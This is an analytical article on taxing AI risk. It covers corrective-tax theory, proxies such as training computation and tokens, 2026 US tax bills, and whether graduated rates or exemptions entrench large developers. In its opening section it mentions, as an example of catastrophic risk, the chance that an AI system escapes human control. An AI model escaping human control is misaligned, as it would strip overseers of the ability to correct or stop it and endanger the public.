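# Graduated rates, exemptions and revenue recycling in taxes on AI risk

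## How a tax on AI risk can favour the largest developers

A tax on AI risk charges AI developers for the dangers their work creates for other people. Economists call this a corrective tax, or a Pigouvian tax, after the English economist Arthur Pigou, who set out the reasoning in 1920. No government yet levies one on catastrophic AI risk, such as the chance that a system escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon. But lawmakers have begun to propose AI taxes for other reasons, and economists and lawyers have started to ask whether a tax could also restrain dangerous work.

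A tax on AI risk could protect the largest developers from competition, because they can bear costs that would put a newcomer out of business. Entrenchment here means a lasting increase in the advantage that incumbents (established large developers) have over entrants (new or small developers competing with them). Possible remedies include rates that rise with size, exemptions for small developers, credits and refunds, and spending the revenue on computing power that newcomers can use. Judging these remedies requires knowing which part of the tax favours large developers.

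### Pricing harm to others

External harm is a cost, or an expected cost, that an activity puts on people outside the transaction. One of Pigou's examples was factory smoke. The owner pays for coal and labour but not for the dirt that settles on the neighbours, so he makes more smoke than he would if he had to pay for the damage. The worst harms from AI have not happened, so a tax has to price the probability of a disaster times its size. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives the example of a deployment with a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage on average, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Suing afterwards would not recover the money, because the developer would be bankrupt or the courts would have stopped working.

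Developers already take some of the harm from a catastrophe into account, because it would ruin them too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that share the risk of catastrophe while competing to finish first. Each lab bears only part of the hazard its own speed adds. In the paper's calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule on research effort that applied to all three would stretch this to 69 months. These results depend on scenario assumptions. The model also leaves out losses to everyone except the labs, so it probably understates the external harm. Most of the extra risk from racing in the model comes from the prize for winning, and a nominal charge would be unlikely to change much when the prize is so large.

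The textbook rule is that the marginal rate, the tax due on one more unit of the taxed activity, should equal the harm that unit does to outsiders. If the harm is $1 million and the rate matches it, a developer who would gain $1.3 million from the unit goes ahead, and one who would gain $600,000 does not. At half that rate, both go ahead, and the second does more harm than good. At double the rate, neither does, and society loses the first developer's unit, whose benefit would have exceeded its harm. Faivre and Cen (2026), in their survey *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give the same rule and describe three ways a firm may respond: doing less of the taxed activity, switching to something less harmful, or raising its prices, which reduces demand.

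The rule is the same for every taxpayer. A unit that does $1 million of harm should be taxed $1 million, whether a large developer or a start-up is responsible for it.

The rule is hard to apply to AI. Weil points out that it is fairly clear how much a ton of carbon dioxide adds to climate risk, but not how much a particular action by an AI lab adds to AI risk, and he prefers legal liability for that reason. A commenter on *Data Taxation: A Proposal for Slowing Down AGI Progress*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that the first company to train a more capable model creates more risk than companies that later train similar ones. If so, a single rate overcharges the followers, and small developers are more likely to be followers.

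Disagreement about the risk itself creates another difficulty. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a developer who chooses between releasing an algorithm to everyone and testing it on a few users first, and who is more optimistic about the dangers than the rest of society. When the regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs, taxes based on expected or realised harm fail to produce the right amount of testing. A tax charged only after a disaster, for example, has little effect on a developer who is sure there won't be one. They prefer a system of staged approval. They also note that Gans (2025), by contrast, found that a tax set in advance can achieve the best outcome, in a model without these hidden disagreements. AI developers do disagree about risk, so it seems safer to treat a corrective tax as a rough price that works alongside direct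 rules on testing and release.

### What a government could measure

A tax needs a base, the measured quantity on which the taxpayer owes money, but catastrophic risk cannot be measured directly. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists possible bases from data centre electricity to company revenue, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) includes carbon emissions and FLOPs, the arithmetic operations that a computer performs. The main options for a tax on risk are training computation, tokens, revenue and electricity, all of which are proxies that mismeasure risk in different ways.

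Training computation is the measure most closely connected with what a model can do, and the European Union's AI Act already presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes several ways developers can add capability after training. They can have a model sample many answers or reason for longer, run it inside software that gives it tools and memory, or shrink it to fit on consumer hardware. A capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in one design may need only 10<sup>24</sup> in another that uses more computation when it runs. Under a tax on training computation, the second developer would pay a hundredth as much for a comparable danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, typically takes less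 than 1 percent of the original computation. Ansari still considers computation thresholds useful for a first screening. A tax needs a more accurate measure than screening does, because every error changes the bill.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a point-of-sale surcharge on tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. The surcharge is meant to address unemployment and lost public revenue rather than catastrophe. They acknowledge that the same sentence yields a different number of tokens in different models and languages, and Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports the related complaint that a token is hard to define. The bigger problem for catastrophic risk is incomplete coverage. Faivre and Cen observe that a token tax on customers misses training, and it would also miss a dangerous model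 that the developer used only in-house. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, note that the tax falls on productive and wasteful users alike.

Revenue is easy to audit, but it measures what customers will pay rather than how much risk a model poses. A popular homework helper may earn billions, while a dangerous model released as a free download earns nothing. Utilities already meter electricity, and taxing it suits the harms that data centres do to local grids. It is harder to separate the electricity used for AI from that used for a data centre's other work, and a kilowatt-hour used for weather forecasts would be taxed the same as one used for a model that can break into computers.

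Taxing computation or power as a proxy for risk can favour large developers. A developer with better algorithms or chips gets more capability out of each unit of computation or power, so it pays less tax for the same danger. This helps incumbents if they have the better algorithms and chips. Faivre and Cen also warn that large firms could avoid a tax on purchases of computing power by running their own data centres, leaving only firms that rent computing power to pay it. They propose taxing each unit of data centre use, including a firm's use of its own data centres.

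### The same rate, a different burden

Suppose the government has solved the measurement problem. Incumbent A carries out 100 units of taxed activity a year and entrant B carries out 5. Each unit does $1 million of expected harm to outsiders, so the tax is $1 million a unit, as the rule requires. Each firm also spends $4 million on compliance, which covers metering its activity, keeping records, and paying auditors and lawyers.

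| | Incumbent A | Entrant B |
|---|---|---|
| Taxed activity | 100 units | 5 units |
| Tax on the next unit | $1 million | $1 million |
| Tax bill | $100 million | $5 million |
| Compliance cost | $4 million | $4 million |
| Tax and compliance together | $104 million | $9 million |
| Average burden per unit | $1.04 million | $1.80 million |

A firm's average burden is its tax plus its compliance cost, divided by its units of taxed activity. With a tax rate *t*, a fixed compliance cost *F* and *q* units, this equals *t* + *F*/*q*. In this example, the incumbent's advantage comes entirely from the fixed cost of proving how much tax a firm owes. The gap between B and A is $760,000 a unit. Doubling the tax would leave that gap unchanged, whereas halving the compliance cost would halve it.

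This matters most when B decides whether to enter the market. If B's five units would earn $7.5 million before tax and compliance, that would cover the $5 million of harm but not the $9 million total for tax and compliance, so B stays out. If B does enter and grows, its handicap shrinks quickly, with the average burden falling to $1.20 million per unit at 20 units and $1.08 million at 50, so the largest developers stay entrenched only if B never reaches that size.

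*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, by the think tank ITIF, objects to taxes on computing power partly on the grounds that higher costs would discourage adoption, particularly among smaller firms with fewer resources. The argument concerns firms that use AI, and the paper does not estimate the difference in effect between small and large firms. For developers, at least, a per-unit charge puts small firms at a relative disadvantage only when combined with something else, such as a fixed cost or an advantage that large firms already have.

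### Money and influence

One such advantage is cheaper capital. A tax on training falls due before the model has earned anything, so the developer has to finance it. If A can raise money at 5 percent a year, B pays 20 percent, and revenue arrives two years later, each $1 million of tax costs A about $1.10 million and B $1.44 million. Unlike the compliance gap, this gap widens as the tax rate rises.

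A tax on AI risk can also favour companies that are already profitable. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia earn large profits from AI infrastructure and from products that distribute AI. A tax on computation or tokens is due whether or not a company makes a profit. If the law let firms deduct it from income taxed at the US federal rate of 21 percent, a profitable company would immediately recover $210,000 of every $1 million it paid, while an unprofitable one would have to wait until it had profits to set the deduction against. OpenAI and Anthropic are established developers, so this advantage goes to companies with other profitable businesses, which are not necessarily the largest AI developers.

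AI companies may also influence how the tax is written. Faivre and Cen draw on the theory of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own benefit. AI companies have money and technical expertise, while the people who would gain from the tax are scattered, so the companies may win narrow tax bases, convenient exemptions or favourable reporting methods. Faivre and Cen cite evidence that corporate lobbying is associated with lower effective tax rates. A tax shaped this way could protect incumbents and push costs onto smaller firms that build on their models. Relief for small developers is open to the same pressure, since companies can lobby over the definition of "small".

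### Whether taxes are gentler than rules

Faivre and Cen nonetheless favour taking AI taxes seriously. They argue that a tax can price harm, compensate the people AI harms, and fund public oversight that regulators struggle to pay for. Tax authorities already know how to collect and audit, and in the United States a tax bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority. Faivre and Cen weigh these advantages against the possible loss of innovation, the risk that firms move abroad, the difficulty of defining AI, and the chance that companies treat the tax as a fee for carrying on as before. They conclude that carefully targeted taxes could complement regulation but not replace it.

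Faivre and Cen also claim that a tax places a less disproportionate burden on small firms than regulation does. New AI rules often require specialists, whom large companies can hire but small ones have to bring in as expensive consultants, whereas every firm already files taxes. The claim is plausible for a tax on revenue or electricity, which accountants and utilities already record. It is less convincing for a tax on training computation, which would need new metering and probably new kinds of audit, and Faivre and Cen say that corrective taxes depend on precise measurement.

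Even where a tax spreads costs per unit more evenly than a rule does, it can leave a small developer with a larger total bill. Suppose A has 100 taxable units and B has 5. A rule that costs each firm a fixed $4 million works out at $40,000 a unit for A and $800,000 for B. A tax of $1 million a unit, with familiar paperwork that costs each firm only $1 million, works out at $1.01 million a unit for A and $1.20 million for B. But B's total bill rises from $4 million under the rule to $6 million under the tax, and a start-up short of cash may care more about the extra $2 million than about A's much larger bill.

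Anyone designing a tax to protect B has to decide separately how much B pays for its next unit of risk and how much it pays in total. Suppose the government wants to cut B's original $9 million bill to $4 million. It could stop taxing B once the bill reaches $4 million, but B would then go ahead with a further unit that earned it $100,000 and did $1 million of harm to everyone else. Or the government could keep the rate at $1 million per unit and pay B a fixed $5 million however much risk B creates. B's bill is $4 million either way, but with the fixed payment the sixth unit still costs B $1 million.

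## What current tax proposals charge and whom they spare

Members of the US Congress proposed several taxes on AI in 2026, mostly to pay for jobs, public services or the local costs of data centres. None sets its rate by the risk of a catastrophe, but they are still useful to anyone designing a tax on risk, because their drafters had to decide what to measure, how big a "large" company is, and when several companies count as one. All but one are bills before the 119th Congress, and will lapse if they have not passed when it ends in early January 2027.

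### Taxes on AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most drastic proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the US Senate in June 2026. It would collect the tax in shares rather than money, requiring a company to issue enough new shares for the government to own half of it. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, and a founder who owned 20 percent would be left with 10 percent. If the company later issued 5 million shares to investors or employees, it would owe the government another 5 million.

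A company would owe the tax once its gross receipts from AI pass $200 million in a year. AI here includes data centres, computing hardware, advanced robotics and "AI services", which means developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. The Treasury would adjust the computation figure every year as training methods improve. This partly solves the problem Ansari describes, that a fixed threshold misses models that reach the same capability with less training. The computation test applies only to AI services, so a chip maker with enough receipts would owe the tax even if it had never trained a model.

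The bill also has an aggregation rule that counts companies under common control as one taxpayer. Without it, a developer with $600 million in receipts could split itself into four subsidiaries with $150 million each and owe nothing. PYMNTS reports in *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* that a company with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them. New AI companies would owe the tax once they reached the sales threshold.

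A growing company would face a very steep jump in tax at the threshold. A developer worth $4 billion with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing. With another $2 million in receipts, it would owe shares worth about $2 billion, which gives it a strong reason to stay just below the threshold.

The tax barely changes what owners pay for creating risk. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, earns $150 million and does $80 million of expected harm to outsiders. The owners would gain $50 million untaxed. The tax halves both their costs and their earnings, so they still gain $25 million and go ahead. A corrective tax of $80 million would stop them because it exceeds their $50 million gain.

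The bill could also restrain dangerous projects through votes. A seven-person commission would vote the public's shares and choose directors, and its goals would include public safety and fair competition among AI companies. Sanders said this would let Americans "prevent AI developments which will negatively impact their lives", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Half the votes might well be enough to block a project. But the commission would also manage a fund that could pay out 5 percent of its value each year for direct payments, health care, education and housing. It would therefore have a financial reason to approve dangerous projects if they were profitable.

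Representative Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, H.R. 10044, is closer to an ordinary tax. It would charge a company either 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services and certain transactions with affiliated companies, whichever is higher. Those rates apply when unemployment is 5 percent or less, and they increase as unemployment rises (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, that taxing the higher amount prevents companies from gaming the tax by redefining a token.

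The token charge exceeds the revenue charge only when a company's tokens are worth more than 1.5 times its revenue. A developer that sells its services at market prices would presumably pay the 3 percent revenue charge, while one that gives much of its service away might pay the token charge. Osmonbekov notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use and called it a reasonable solution. Since the head of a leading developer finds this rate reasonable, it is unlikely to threaten incumbents, but it is also too low to keep out many entrants by itself.

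In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the Office of Rep. Greg Casar describes the bill as a tax on "large AI companies" but does not say how large. According to the legislative tracker PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the tax would fall on certain firms that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other software builds on. It would exclude some research and nonprofit uses. These exclusions depend on how a model is used, so they could help a university laboratory but not a small commercial developer.

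For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the bill instead taxes the company that deploys the model, and only if that company uses it to reduce its workforce costs. This makes sense for a tax meant to protect jobs. As a tax on catastrophic risk, it would have a serious gap, because a developer could release a dangerous model publicly and owe nothing when others used it.

Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax digital advertising revenue, AI use measured by the data generated, and the "excess profits" of AI firms. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reports that the taxes would fall on the largest technology companies. The proceeds would go into a fund for worker programmes, small businesses and higher unemployment benefits. The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time.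 An excess profits tax would spare most start-ups, since few make a profit, and any large developer still losing money.

Leahey (2026) points out that Kelly's bill taxes AI use by putting a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data. One unit holds about 1,700 words of plain English text, while a short video clip of 10 megabytes comes to a thousand units. Instructions for making a biological weapon could therefore be taxed less than a harmless video.

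### Taxes on data centres

In August 2026 Senator Ron Wyden released *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, a white paper by the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff. It suggests taxing the gross receipts of US data centre operators at a low single-digit rate. Small local operators would be exempt unless they sold services to a hyperscaler, a giant cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. Without this exception, a hyperscaler could avoid the tax by renting from many small operators. Small corporate IT departments would also be exempt if the company did not sell AI or cloud services.

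This exemption helps small data centre operators, most of whom are not small AI developers. Even a small start-up that rents computing power from a hyperscaler would probably pay part of the tax through higher prices.

The white paper has stricter rules for the biggest firms. A company that runs its own AI service in its own data centre may record no sale of computing power, so a tax on receipts would miss it. The white paper would therefore tax either the company's actual receipts or an estimate based on the data centre's costs plus a profit margin, whichever is larger. If the relevant costs were $1 billion and the margin 20 percent, the company would owe tax on at least $1.2 billion even if it sold nothing to outsiders. This would close a loophole that Faivre and Cen warn about, where large firms avoid a tax on purchased computing power by building their own.

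The minimum would apply to operators with, for example, more than $25 billion of data centre assets. Smaller operators would still owe the tax, but usually only on what they actually received. The minimum would also apply to a data centre that provided more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data centres. The rules would cover financing and guarantees that amount to control, so a hyperscaler could not avoid them by having another company own the building.

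One provision slightly favours established firms over newcomers. To target the recent building boom, the white paper would exempt the share of a data centre's assets that dates from before 2024, for all but the largest companies. If $1 million of the assets came into service in 2023 and $4 million in 2025, the tax would fall by 20 percent. At a rate of 3 percent, a medium-sized operator with that mix of assets and receipts of $100 million a year would pay $2.4 million, while a new entrant with the same receipts would pay $3 million.

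The white paper also proposes ending several tax breaks for new data centres, including the right to deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year. Removing that deduction would reduce profitable companies' advantage over unprofitable ones. That advantage may be large, as Ramzanali reports that five profitable technology giants received $75 billion in federal tax breaks of all kinds in 2025.

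Representative Andrea Salinas's Data Center Community Reinvestment Act, H.R. 10102, would impose a simpler tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion taxable kilowatt-hours. The money could fund public land protection, affordable housing, hazardous waste cleanup and infrastructure.

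A data centre that drew 1 megawatt all year would use 8.76 million kilowatt-hours, so crossing the tax threshold would cost its operator about $88,000. A site a thousand times as large would pay the same rate and owe about $88 million. The threshold applies to the data centre rather than the developer, so an AI start-up that rents a few chips in a large data centre gets no relief, while a large technology company might pay nothing on a small site.

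Virginia has enacted an electricity tax, and the Canadian province of Alberta has adopted a 2 percent levy on computer hardware in data centres of 75 megawatts or more. The threshold exempts smaller sites. Companies can offset the Alberta levy against provincial corporate income tax, which favours profitable firms, because a firm that owes enough income tax pays nothing extra, while one that is losing money has to pay the levy and wait to use the offset.

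The five federal proposals differ most in what they count as large:

| Proposal | Charge | Size line and related companies | Use of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders, S. 4825 | Half of the company's equity | AI receipts above $200 million a year; companies under common control count as one | Direct payments, health care, education, housing |
| Casar, H.R. 10044 | The higher of 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue, rising with unemployment | "Large AI companies"; some transactions with affiliates count as revenue | Job creation grants |
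| Kelly, Make AI Work for Americans Act | Taxes on digital advertising, data generated by AI, and excess profits | The largest technology companies | Worker programmes and unemployment benefits |
| Wyden white paper | A low single-digit percentage of data centre receipts | Small local operators exempt unless they sell to a hyperscaler; stricter rules above $25 billion of assets, with some financing counted as control | Undecided, with priority for people whom AI harms economically |
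| Salinas, H.R. 10102 | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Data centres above 1 megawatt | Public lands, housing, waste clean-up, infrastructure |

### How safety laws define a large developer

AI safety laws do address catastrophic risk, and they also treat large and small developers differently. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, covers developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model. All of them must publish certain information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a detailed framework for managing catastrophic risk.

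New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer by its spending on computation, with a threshold of $100 million. The amended act instead uses a threshold of $500 million in revenue, as does a federal discussion draft by Representative Jay Obernolte. In *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the law firm McGuireWoods expects the federal draft's mandatory duties to affect only a small number of leading developers. The draft would also prevent states from specifically regulating the development of AI models, so it could displace parts of the California and New York laws.

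In the European Union's AI Act, the 10<sup>25</sup> line for systemic risk applies to every developer, whatever its revenue.

Whether a law measures revenue or computation matters most for a well-funded developer that has few customers. A laboratory that has raised several billion dollars from investors, earns $50 million a year and trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would owe nothing under the Sanders bill, because its receipts are below $200 million. In California it would have the basic duties but not the additional ones for large developers. New York's original spending test would probably have counted it as large, but the amended revenue test does not. If it offered the model in Europe, it would have to meet the full requirements for systemic risk.

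A revenue threshold protects entrants and is easy to check against a company's accounts. But computation is a better first guide to danger than revenue, even though companies can get around a computation threshold in the ways Ansari describes. A computation threshold, however, gives no relief to a small company trying to build a model as capable as the incumbents'.

### How far these taxes are from a price on risk

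For the same laboratory, the proposed charges would be small compared with the harm that a risk tax would have to price. If each of its chips performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, training the model would take about 194 million kilowatt-hours. Salinas's tax on that electricity would cost the laboratory roughly $1.9 million if the data centre passed all of it on. If the laboratory counted as large, Casar's 3 percent charge on its $50 million of revenue would add $1.5 million a year.

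A 3 percent revenue tax would raise $2 billion, the expected harm in Weil's example, only if the deployment earned about $67 billion. Weil's figures are hypothetical, and most models are surely less dangerous. But even an expected harm of $100 million would far exceed what this laboratory would pay under the two bills together.

The lawmakers sponsoring these taxes have mostly had in mind lost jobs and the costs to communities near data centres, not catastrophes. Casar argues in The American Prospect that an AI tax should target the companies that stand to make billions by laying people off. Kelly also wants the companies that benefit most from AI to invest in workers. A corrective tax is still a recognised option, since the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) lists three broad uses of the taxing power: addressing the specific harms of AI, distributing income more fairly and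 giving the public a stake in AI companies. Ramzanali adds speculative investment and concentrated power to the problems that AI taxes might address.

The right rate depends partly on the tax's aim. Gordon and Patel point out that a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. A shrinking base is a problem if the tax is meant to fund a jobs programme, but it may be a sign of success if the tax is meant to reduce risk. If developers gave up a dangerous activity because the tax made it unprofitable, the tax would achieve its aim even though it raised nothing from that activity.

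The tax rate in Casar's bill rises with unemployment, which might track risk a little, because AI systems able to replace large numbers of workers would probably also be more capable of causing a catastrophe. But unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, and AI would raise it only after companies had put the systems to work. A developer could train a dangerous model and use it privately for months without affecting the unemployment rate. Every company would also pay the same higher rate, including those whose models were harmless.

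### A tax meant to slow AI down

*Data Taxation: A Proposal for Slowing Down AGI Progress*, the Effective Altruism Forum post, proposes a tax with a different main aim, which is to delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Raising money is secondary. The post also treats size differently, using a formula that exempts small training runs.

The post's approach would exempt small runs rather than small companies, so a start-up and a technology giant could both run small experiments untaxed, and both would pay the tax on a large run. This is closer to the principle that equal danger should be taxed equally, provided that the size of a run is a reasonable guide to its danger. It would also exempt most academic research without the need to define a university, a nonprofit or a small business.

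An exemption of this kind would be much less help to a company trying to compete with the largest developers. The company would probably need a training run as large as theirs to build a comparable model, and it would owe the tax before the model earned any revenue. The Sanders bill would exempt such a company until its AI receipts passed $200 million, but would also leave the risk from its training run untaxed.

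## Tax rates that rise with a developer's size

Many countries charge higher income tax rates on higher earnings, and a government could tax AI risk in the same way. Under a graduated rate, a developer pays a low rate on its first units of risk and a higher rate only on the units above a set step. With a rate of *t*<sub>1</sub> on the first *b* units and *t*<sub>2</sub> on the rest, a developer with *q* units owes

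*T*(*q*) = *t*<sub>1</sub> × min(*q*, *b*) + *t*<sub>2</sub> × max(*q* − *b*, 0).

Incumbent A again has 100 units and entrant B has 5, and each unit does $1 million of harm. The government replaces the flat rate of $1 million per unit with $0.5 million per unit on the first 20 and $1.1 million per unit above that. A owes $10 million on its first 20 units and $88 million on the other 80.

| | Flat rate | Graduated rate |
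|---|---|---|
| A's tax bill | $100 million | $98 million |
| B's tax bill | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Tax on A's next unit | $1 million | $1.1 million |
| Tax on B's next unit | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| A's average burden, with compliance | $1.04 million | $1.02 million |
| B's average burden, with compliance | $1.80 million | $1.30 million |

This lets B enter the market, because its five units would earn $7.5 million before tax and compliance, which now cost it $6.5 million. But those units cause $5 million of harm and require $4 million of compliance work, so society loses $1.5 million unless the extra competition is worth at least that much.

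Both firms now face the wrong price for their next unit. Society loses $50,000 when A turns down a unit that would earn $1.05 million. It loses $400,000 when B goes ahead with a unit that earns $600,000, and B can repeat this until it reaches 20 units. If B found 15 such units, it would earn $9 million from them and do $15 million of harm.

A also has a reason to break itself up. If it split into five companies with 20 units each, they would owe $50 million in total, and A would save $32 million even after paying five sets of compliance costs. A graduated rate therefore needs an aggregation rule like the one in the Sanders bill.

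### When a rising rate matches the harm

A graduated rate is corrective if one more unit does more harm at a large scale than at a small one. If a developer's first 20 units did $0.5 million of harm each and later ones did $1.1 million each, the schedule above would match the harm exactly. Large developers' greater total harm is not enough to make a graduated rate corrective, because a flat rate already charges A 20 times as much as B.

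The harm also has to depend on the individual developer's scale. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a large factory or a small one, because the damage depends on total emissions. Some AI risk may work the same way. If each unit of activity speeds up a race among all the labs, the right rate might rise as the industry grows, but it would be the same for A and B.

Carlton and Loury (1980), in *Limitation of Pigouvian Taxes*, study the more general case, in which damage depends separately on the number of firms and on how much each one produces. One developer with 100 units could then be more or less dangerous than 20 developers with 5 units each. A single tax per unit generally cannot produce both the right number of firms and the right firm size.

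If the expected harm from a training run is proportional to *C*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *C* is the computation used, the harm from an extra operation rises with scale only when *k* is greater than 1. For example, if a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations does $1 million of expected harm, a run of 10<sup>26</sup>, ten times as large, would have to do more than $10 million.

There seems to be no good estimate of *k*. The best reason to think it is above 1 is that some dangerous abilities are of little use until they are nearly complete. A model that can help with nine of the ten steps towards a weapon may be almost harmless until it can help with the tenth. But developers usually have to multiply computation many times over to get steady improvements, so each extra operation adds less capability than the one before. The weapon example seems to justify a low rate on small runs and a steep one near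 the frontier, but it gives little indication of where the rate should jump, and that point would keep moving as training methods improved.

### Firm, model or training run

If rates rose with the size of each training run, developers could easily lower their tax by dividing runs, although run size seems to be the measure closest to the danger. A developer could train a 60-unit model in three stages of 20 units, each starting from where the last one ended, and owe $30 million instead of $54 million. Faivre and Cen warn that exemptions based on model size could encourage gaming, and a schedule based on runs would be even easier to game.

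Adding up all the computation that went into a model avoids this problem but raises another when B improves a model that someone else trained. If B adds one unit to a 60-unit model that A has released publicly, B owes $0.5 million when only its own computation counts, but $1.1 million when its unit counts as the sixty-first. The higher charge makes more sense if the extra unit makes an already powerful model more dangerous.

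If a tax measures size by firm, a company with 50 models of 2 units each pays the top rate on most of them, even though none is large. This odd result could still be right if the danger comes from everything the company holds, for example because a single break-in could expose all its models. Measuring by firm also suits a government that mainly wants to limit corporate power.

For catastrophic risk, the model is probably the best unit. But a schedule based on model size would give little protection to an entrant trying to match A's best model, and the exemption for small training runs in *Data Taxation* has the same problem.

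### Why market power calls for a lower rate

Economists have a further objection to charging dominant firms more. A firm with market power already sells less than is best for society in order to keep its price high. If its product also does harm, a tax equal to the full harm can cut sales too far. James Buchanan made this argument in 1969, and in 1980 Barnett worked out the best tax rate for a monopolist.

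Rudik's lecture *Non competitive output markets* goes through the derivation. In the simplest case, each unit sold does a fixed amount of harm *D*, costs *C* to make and sells for *P*:

1. Another unit benefits society as long as buyers value it at more than its cost plus its harm, so the best level of output is where *P* = *C* + *D*.
2. To sell another unit, the firm has to lower its price a little for everyone. The unit therefore brings in only *P* − *P*/|*ε*|, where |*ε*| is the absolute elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent.
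3. A firm that pays a tax of *t* per unit keeps expanding until *P* − *P*/|*ε*| = *C* + *t*.
4. Putting the two conditions together gives *t* = *D* − *P*/|*ε*|.

With harm of $3, a price of $10 and an elasticity of 5, the best rate is $3 − $10/5 = $1. The firm's own cost is $7 per unit, so each unit costs society $10 including the harm, which is what buyers pay. If the firm had to pay the full $3 and the elasticity stayed the same, it would raise its price to $12.50, and people willing to pay $11 or $12 would go without something that costs society $10. With an elasticity of 2 and the same price and harm, the best rate would be $3 − $10/2 = −$2, which is a subsidy.

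If A is the dominant developer, this is an argument for charging it less than B, the opposite of a graduated rate. The size of the discount depends on the harm. *Effluent taxation in monopoly markets* reports Asch and Seneca's finding that charging a monopolist for the full harm can make society better or worse off, depending on how large the harm is compared with the gap between the firm's price and its costs. If the harm in the example were $100 rather than $3, the price would have to be $107 and the best rate would be about $79, or 79 percent of the harm instead of a third. For a product with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe, the discount for market power would probably be fairly small compared with the tax.

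The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from the American cement industry, which emits a lot of carbon dioxide and has only a few producers in each region. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2013), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, fitted a model to 25 years of data on the industry and used it to simulate a carbon price. In the simulations, charging firms for the full harm of their emissions led some to close or shrink, which left the industry more concentrated. At a carbon price of $21 a ton, the loss to society was negligible if the model held each plant's capacity fixed, but over $1 billion if firms could close plants or stop investing. A tax with the same rate for every firm can therefore entrench the firms that survive it.

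Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, a summary of the later published version, puts the best tax rate at $15 a ton inland and $5 on the coast when a ton of carbon dioxide does $45 of harm. The coastal rate is lower because untaxed foreign cement would replace much of the lost production there. When imports are taxed too, the best coastal rate rises to $25, more than the inland rate, because coastal markets are more competitive. The summary notes that Oates and Strassmann argued in 1984 that the benefits of a pollution tax would usually be much larger than the losses from market power. The cement results are evidence against that, at least for moderate harms.

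A discount for A is harder to defend when A can make its product safer as well as sell less of it. At a rate of $1, A would not spend $2 on a precaution that prevented $3 of harm. Rudik shows that a single tax then cannot achieve the best result, because it has to influence both decisions. The best compromise is a smaller discount. If preventing $3 of harm typically reduced sales by only a fifth of a unit, with precautions preventing the rest of the harm, the discount would fall from $2 to 40 cents and the rate would be $2.60.

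The government could use two instruments, charging A the full $3 for harm and paying it $2 for every unit it sold. A would then take the precaution and produce the right amount. Competition law is probably a better second instrument, because few voters would want to subsidise the sales of a dominant AI company. With either one, the government can still charge for the full harm.

For markets with several unequal firms, Long and Soubeyran (2002), in *Selective Penalization Of Polluters*, find that the best tax rates are higher for firms with higher production costs, even when all firms pollute equally per unit, because this shifts production to the firms with the lowest costs. In their model, if a dollar of public revenue is worth $1.50 because it lets the government cut other harmful taxes, a firm whose costs are $1 higher than its rival's before tax should have costs $1.50 higher after tax.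 Simpson (1995), in *Optimal pollution taxation in a Cournot duopoly*, finds that even a single rate for two unequal firms may need to exceed the harm from pollution, for the same reason.

B would often be the high-cost firm, so these results favour A. But they apply to firms whose costs don't change and that compete to sell an identical product. They leave out the main reasons to protect entrants, which are that B might learn to produce more cheaply than A or invent something better, and that it is dangerous for one company to control a very powerful technology.

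### How free entry changes the answer

The monopoly formula assumes a fixed number of firms. In *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure*, Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas let firms enter until profits fall to zero, and find that the best tax can then exceed the harm.

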